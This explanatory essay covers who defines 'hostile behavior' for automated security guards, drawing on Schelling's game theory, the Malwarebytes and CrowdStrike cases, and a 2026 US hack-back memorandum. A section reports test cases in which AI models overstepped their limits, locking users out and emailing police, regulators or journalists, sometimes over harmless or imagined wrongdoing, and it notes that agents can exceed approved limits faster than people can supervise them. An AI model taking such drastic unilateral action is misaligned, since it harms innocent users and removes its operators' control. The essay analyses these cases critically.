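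### The incentive to strike first

If both sides act on signs of hostility, each must also consider how its own precautions look to the other. Suppose the partner firm has a guard too, and each guard can wipe the other organization's computers. After hearing rumors of an attack, the organization copies its files to a backup, cancels old access keys and scans the network it shares with the partner. These precautions are sensible, but an attacker might do the same before a strike, so the partner's guard goes on alert. The organization's guard then detects the alert.

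The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem with nuclear war in mind. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether two rational players could reason themselves into a war that neither wanted. The payoffs below come from an example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). Each cell lists the organization's payoff first.

| | Partner waits | Partner strikes |
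|---|---|---|
| **Organization waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **Organization strikes** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Both do best if both wait. But suppose there is a probability *p* that the partner will strike anyway, perhaps because its guard makes a mistake. The organization's expected payoffs are:

- Waiting: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−0.5) = 1 − 1.5*p*
- Striking: (1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × 0 = 0.5 − 0.5*p*

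Waiting is better when *p* is below 0.5. If *p* is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and striking 0.4. If *p* is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 and striking 0.2, so the organization should strike even though it would prefer peace. The partner can work this out too, and will then want to strike first.

The threshold depends on how much a first strike achieves. If striking alone is worth 0.9 and being struck while waiting is worth −0.9, waiting is better only when *p* is below 10%. A more powerful wiping tool would therefore make both sides less safe, even if neither intended to use it first.

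Schelling found that fear doesn't grow step by step between players who calculate coolly and know each other's basic probability of striking. If both probabilities are below a threshold, both players wait, and if either is above it, both strike. Fear can grow step by step when people act out of nervousness, as in his example of a householder and a burglar who confront each other, each becoming more likely to shoot as the other looks more frightened.

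An automatic guard can behave like the nervous householder if someone programs it to lower its threshold for striking when the other side goes on alert. Suppose each guard's chance of striking is a 10% chance of doing so by mistake, plus half its estimate of the other's chance of striking. The two estimates settle at 20%, since 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 20%. If each guard instead adds 0.8 of the other's chance, they settle at 50%, and waiting is no longer better than striking.

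Schelling suggests that a player can gain by visibly limiting its own ability to attack by surprise, or even by paying to improve the other side's warning system. The organization could announce its scans in advance and give the partner a number to call. It could also give up the wiping tool and keep only the ability to refuse requests. Refusing requests doesn't disable the partner's guard, so neither side would gain much protection by acting first.

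### Reversible effects before a hostile act

The best reason to act early is that some harms are permanent. After a thief publishes stolen records, punishing the thief won't make them secret again. Even a guard that diverts thieves quickly may lose a couple of hundred records before it confirms a theft. In war, the first strike may kill the person who was waiting for proof. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the USS *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The US military then made clear to its commanders in the Gulf that they didn't have to be shot at before responding, and the attack on the *Stark* was one of the factors in Rogers's decision.

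A reasonable compromise is to respond to signs of an attack only with reversible effects, and to reserve permanent ones for a client that has committed a hostile act. When a client tries several locked folders, the guard could hold its next request for ten minutes and ask staff to approve it. This would keep a thief from getting anything during the hold and bring help to an employee who is only lost. O'Meara similarly advises states to limit their first cyber responses until they know the full extent of the threat.

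Whether an effect is reversible depends on who suffers it. A ten-minute hold is trivial for the archivist but could be disastrous for a doctor who needs a patient's allergy record. Repeated holds also add up, and a partner whose agent has to wait every night may miss its deadlines just as it would under a ban. Each hold should therefore expire automatically unless a person renews it, and the organization should exempt emergency requests or answer them first.

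The client also needs a realistic way to respond. Flight 655's crew may never have heard the radio warnings, or may not have realized the warnings were meant for them. A message to the partner firm's agent at 3 a.m. could also go unanswered if the agent ignores it and nobody is awake to read it. The guard shouldn't treat silence as evidence of hostility unless it knows that an innocent client would have received the message and been able to answer.

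The compromise works best for a defender who controls what the attacker wants. For example, the guard can hold back a record for ten minutes. A warship's crew has no way to delay a missile, and if the *Vincennes* had faced a real attack, its crew could have died waiting for a completed act. The organization doesn't face that danger, so it has little excuse for wiping a computer because of something its owner might do.

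## Who decides what counts as hostile

An organization can forbid its guard to wipe a computer based only on a prediction of hostile behavior, but that protection lasts only until someone edits the rule. After the edit, the guard uses the same wiping tool and still acts only on "hostile" behavior, but against different people.

### Choosing a target without naming it

Anyone who knows a target's habits and can write conditions freely can use a behavioral trigger to single out that target. Suppose a manager at the organization has quarreled with the partner firm. He isn't allowed to add the firm to a blocklist, but he can propose new behavioral rules. He searches the logs and notices that the partner's agent is the only client that fetches records in batches of 64 after midnight. He then writes a rule that treats this pattern as hostile, which affects only the partner without naming it.

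A reviewer could run a new rule on old logs and list every client it would have hit. A rule that hits only one client in ten thousand deserves an explanation, although a rule written in good faith after a real attack may also match only the attacker.

The manager could instead keep the rule and change the data it relies on. If the guard halts any client that exports files after opening a sealed folder, he could mark the partner's shared folder as sealed. He could also delete the logged approval for the security tester's work. An intruder with the same access would more likely exempt their own client. Protecting the definition therefore requires protecting the lists, labels and logs it relies on, as well as its wording.

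Four parties commonly hold this power, and each has different weaknesses.

| Who holds the definition | Speed of a change | Knowledge | Accountability | Motive for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's operator | Minutes, if staff are awake | Knows its own testers and partners, but little about attacks elsewhere | Contracts and lawsuits | Winning disputes, passing losses to outsiders |
| A security vendor | Minutes, on millions of machines | Sees attacks on many customers, but not each customer's arrangements | Customers, rivals and courts, mostly afterward | Hurting competitors, selling more protection |
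| A state | Days to months | Has intelligence and legal powers, but a limited view of private networks | Courts, legislators and voters, where secrecy allows | Political or diplomatic advantage |
| The AI model itself | Seconds | Reads everything it receives, but often can't check it | None of its own, so its developer or operator must answer for it | No established motive, but bad training or planted text can have the same result |

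Of the four, the operator is best placed to decide what counts as hostile when the effects are mild and limited to its own server. It knows whom it has hired, and it loses business if it refuses honest clients. But a wipe takes effect on someone else's computer, which the operator knows very little about.

### Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes

Most organizations buy their definitions from a security vendor, which may have commercial reasons to call a program dangerous. Enigma Software and Malwarebytes sell competing programs that remove unwanted software. In October 2016 Malwarebytes revised its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs" and began flagging and blocking two of Enigma's programs. Enigma sued, alleging that Malwarebytes had changed the criteria to hurt its business. Malwarebytes defended the label as a judgment about software its users might not want.

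Malwarebytes relied on a US law that protects a company from some lawsuits when it helps users block material it considers objectionable. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that this protection doesn't cover blocking a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. In 2023 the same court held that a security company that calls a rival's software "malicious" and a "threat" is making a factual claim that a court can test, so Enigma could sue over false advertising. A dissenting judge feared that such lawsuits would discourage security companies from flagging dangerous programs.

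Both appeals concerned whether the case could go ahead, so neither decided whether the labels were false or what Malwarebytes's motive was. They establish that a US vendor can't escape all court review by calling its definition an opinion. But the second ruling came more than six years after the labels, and a small company could go out of business in that time. Enigma also knew which program had blocked its products, whereas a client that receives only a vague refusal may never find out whose definition it met.

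### The CrowdStrike update

A vendor can do more damage by accident. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks, and the company frequently sends it files that define what it should look for. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a new file for detecting the misuse of named pipes, which programs use to exchange data. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million Windows machines.

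In its own analysis, CrowdStrike traced the fault to a mismatch between the new file, whose format called for 21 pieces of information, and the software on customers' machines, which supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never had to read it. The new file required a specific value, so the software tried to read an item that didn't exist. Because the software ran so deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole machine. The program that checked new files before release also had a flaw and passed this one.

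CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed each time they started and couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over several days.

The file didn't misclassify anyone's behavior, so this was not a false positive. An update from another vendor, McAfee, had caused a false positive earlier, in April 2010. It identified a normal part of Windows XP as a virus, and computers around the world lost their network connections or kept restarting. In both cases the vendor had permission to change the definition, and no attacker was involved.

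Some CrowdStrike customers had stayed one or two versions behind on the software so that others would find the faults first. That choice didn't apply to definition files, which reached everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing them in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive. Had the faulty file gone to 1% of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. However, a staged release leaves the last customers waiting longer for protection against a new attack.

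### The US memorandum of August 12, 2026

A state can give a definition of hostile behavior legal force. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum President Trump signed on August 12, orders the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security to create a program for attacking foreign criminals' computers. Vetted American companies will break into those computers under government direction, to spy or to disrupt and destroy.

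A target must be a foreign group that "conducts cyber-enabled crime" against the US government, a US person or US interests. It must not be an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under one's direction. The definition therefore begins with behavior and adds two tests of identity. The public text does not require an attack to be under way. Once officials decide that a group qualifies, they can approve an operation against it while it is inactive, much as a commander can against a force declared hostile.

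The memorandum doesn't say which crimes count. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, raised this problem on a panel summarized in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Someone asked whether officials could use the program to spy on foreign groups that try to influence US politics. Bailey couldn't rule it out, though he hoped existing law would forbid it. Officials could widen the set of targets by reading "crime" more broadly.

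Officials must assume that a group is neither part of a foreign government nor wholly run by one unless "clear intelligence" establishes the connection. They must not assume that the group is criminal. Still, when there is doubt, the presumption about governments favors attacking, whereas the Red Cross guidance on civilians in war favors protection.

In Russia, it is often unclear whether criminal hackers are separate from the state, because the intelligence services tolerate, protect or occasionally recruit them. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (2026) reports that, according to the US Treasury, the alleged leader of the Evil Corp crime group worked for Russia's security service while his organization robbed people for profit. Such a group would apparently still qualify as a target under the presidential memorandum, because the state doesn't wholly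 operate it. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026), by two researchers at CSIS, a Washington policy institute, says the memorandum forbids action against any state-associated group, but the memorandum's text excludes far fewer groups.

The presumption is meant to avoid delay. CSIS estimates that separating state hackers from criminals could take months of intelligence work, by which time the chance to act may be gone. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told Defense One that the rule could also force Moscow to either acknowledge a group or let it take the damage. He added that accidentally hitting Russian intelligence personnel would have much more serious consequences.

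Two executive directors, one from each department, must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They can't approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. But the companies propose the operations, and they may sign commercial agreements with businesses that supply information about threats. A company could therefore propose an operation against a group that has harmed its paying client. It must disclose those agreements to the government, so the directors have a chance to notice the conflict of interest.

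A company that finds its operation exceeding the approved limits must stop, follow procedures to minimize the effects and notify the government immediately. The memorandum's examples are unintentionally targeting a US person, a computer in the United States or a computer that a US person controls. Hitting a clinic's server in Portugal that criminals had hijacked wouldn't exceed the limits if the approved plan included that server. The duty also depends on the contractor noticing its own mistake. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official writing for Aspen Digital (2026), objects that "every action in the sequence belongs to the contractor".

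The memorandum lets the departments require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. The bond is optional, although some accounts treat it as compulsory. The memorandum doesn't promise the money to anyone the company harms. A company that attacked the wrong computer exactly as approved would keep its bond, so the bond deters disobedience but not bad targeting. Lynch compares it to the bonds of $5,000 or $10,000 that the Continental Congress demanded in 1776 from privateers, private ships licensed to attack enemy ships. He argues that governments command their agents but require bonds from their licensees, so a bond suggests that the companies will have a licensee's freedom.

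It is unclear who would compensate the Portuguese clinic. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a victim might sue the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act exempts lawfully authorized law enforcement work, but it is unsettled whether this exemption covers a private contractor. The company could also face prosecution in Portugal, where a US contract gives it no immunity.

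### The missing procedures and the debate

The departments had 60 days, until October 11, to write operating procedures that would settle many of these questions. Four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not resolved payment and protections for companies. No public version of the procedures appears to have come out by early December. Some may stay secret because parts must follow a classified annex.

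The administration's main argument is the scale of the crime. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) reports that American consumers lost more than $20.8 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The CSIS researchers support the program with conditions. They want the government to give participating companies a list of permitted targets, and they suggest starting with something limited, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. With a list, companies would no longer have to decide whether a target has state ties, but the program would then target almost entirely by identity.

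Critics dispute both the authority and the design. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said the administration should have worked with Congress, according to The Record's *Trump taps cyber firms to go on offensive against criminals* (2026). Lynch would rather expand takedowns that use warrants, allied police and private experts. On the Institute for Security and Technology's panel, Nick Leiserson said companies are supposed to make operations faster, but officials must check that each operation won't spoil an investigation or a spy operation, and the checks use up the time saved.

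Leiserson's objection is strong if the aim is to stop attacks in progress, since two officials can't read a proposal during an eight-minute intrusion. It matters less for a scam network that has run for years. The memorandum encourages the government to automate parts of the program, which could shorten the delay but also weaken the review. Crowell (2026), another law firm, warns that AI agents used in these operations could exceed their approved limits faster than people can supervise them. Chertoff (2026) adds in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that an agent that evades its limits is by definition outside government supervision, so the company may lose whatever legal protection supervision gave it.

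### AI models that judge wrongdoing for themselves

An AI guard may act on an idea of wrongdoing that nobody wrote into its definition of hostile behavior. In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card, or testing report, for its new model Claude Opus 4. Some tests gave the model control of a computer, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, and an instruction to act boldly or take initiative. The model often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. In one test, it told US regulators about apparent fraud in a drug trial.

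Kushal Agrawal and colleagues studied this behavior more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), using staged cases of misconduct. The rate at which agents reported misconduct to outsiders varied widely between model families. Telling an agent to act morally raised the rate substantially, while giving it a more complicated task, or more tools and a detailed workflow, lowered it. An operator could therefore unknowingly change what its guard treats as hostile by adding a sentence about ethics to the guard's instructions.

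The models' judgment was sometimes poor. When Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing AI behavior, in October 2025, it described trials in which some models tried to report a company for supposed misconduct that was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, a Claude model wrongly concluded that it had closed its vending machine business. When the $2 daily fee continued, the model tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI.

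These were all tests, and several encouraged bold action, so they don't measure how often deployed models do such things. But they show that a model can judge for itself who is hostile and act on that judgment with whatever tools it has.

The case for letting models act is that they may be the only witnesses. A company that replaces its accountants with AI agents also removes the people who might have refused to falsify the accounts or told the authorities. If the agents obey every order, a dishonest manager needs fewer accomplices. A model that is certain its operator is poisoning a river seems to have much the same reason to speak up as an employee.

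An employee who suspects wrongdoing can visit the site, ask a colleague or wait a week, and will have to answer for a false accusation. A model often has only the documents it was given, which an attacker may have forged to trigger a countermeasure. Copies of a model also share its mistakes, so a single kind of misjudgment could lock out innocent users in many places.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks Claude to basically rule out reporting severe misconduct to outsiders for now, because Claude's judgment isn't good enough and society has no system for handling such reports. The constitution accepts that reporting could be right in principle once other options have failed. Claude may still raise concerns or decline to take part.

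The distinction between declining and intervening also makes sense for the guard. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the break-in at Hugging Face, and a mistaken refusal there would have lost only a test result. A guard that suspects its own operator could likewise refuse to carry out a wipe and report its suspicion to a person named in advance. If it could lock the operator out on its own judgment, anyone able to fool it could get the operator locked out. However, a guard limited to refusal can't stop a crime that doesn't need its help.

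### Safeguards on changing the definition

No single safeguard would have prevented all these failures. Six of them cover different ones.

**Signed definitions** stop an outsider from substituting a false rule. The rule's author uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the file, and the guard checks it with a matching public key before loading the rule. Changing even one character makes the check fail. A signature proves where a file came from but not that it is correct, so it would not have stopped CrowdStrike's faulty update, which came from CrowdStrike itself. The lists and labels that the rule consults need signatures too, or the quarreling manager can still mark the shared folder as sealed.

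Two-person approval stops a single insider, because the manager would have to persuade a colleague to accept his rule about batches of 64. The second person should have a different employer or chain of command, and should see which clients the rule would have hit in the past month. The August memorandum involves two departments, but both serve the same president, so their agreement protects less against a political order than against one official's error.

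Expiry dates remove emergency rules that everyone has forgotten. Without one, a strict rule written during an attack might make sense for 48 hours and then block honest clients for years. But a necessary rule could also expire over a holiday, when nobody is around to renew it. When a rule expires, the guard could fall back on refusing suspicious requests but lose permission to do anything harsher.

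**Logs** expose secret changes to the rule. Each entry should record who changed the rule, when, and on what evidence. Each entry can also include a hash of the one before it, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. The organization also needs to keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere, since an insider who controls the whole log could recompute the chain. A log doesn't prevent changes, and it helps only if someone other than the rule's author reads it.

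Appeals catch mistakes that the rule's author doesn't know about. The partner firm can explain that its agent has fetched batches of 64 for years, but only if the guard notifies the firm that a rule has blocked the agent and tells it whom to contact. Someone other than the rule's author should decide the appeal quickly, because a court case as slow as Enigma's wouldn't help a firm that needs its records by morning. Appeals also work only for effects that the organization can undo.

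**A protected list** limits the damage when every other safeguard fails. It covers systems that the guard may never wipe or disable, such as hospitals, emergency services and power stations, whatever their behavior. Because identity overrides behavior for these systems, attackers will try to work from them. The guard should therefore still be able to refuse a hospital's suspicious requests, as long as it has another way to answer urgent ones. The list will always be incomplete, and a hijacked clinic server rented from a cloud company may not be recognizable as a clinic's.

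These safeguards slow down changes, which is a problem when the definition is wrong and doing harm. The organization can reduce this problem by letting one person on duty immediately suspend a rule or switch the guard to a milder effect, while requiring two people and a trial on old logs to add a rule, make an effect more severe or remove a system from the protected list. An intruder who stole the duty officer's password couldn't direct the guard against anyone but could weaken it, so each suspension should alert other staff and expire within hours.
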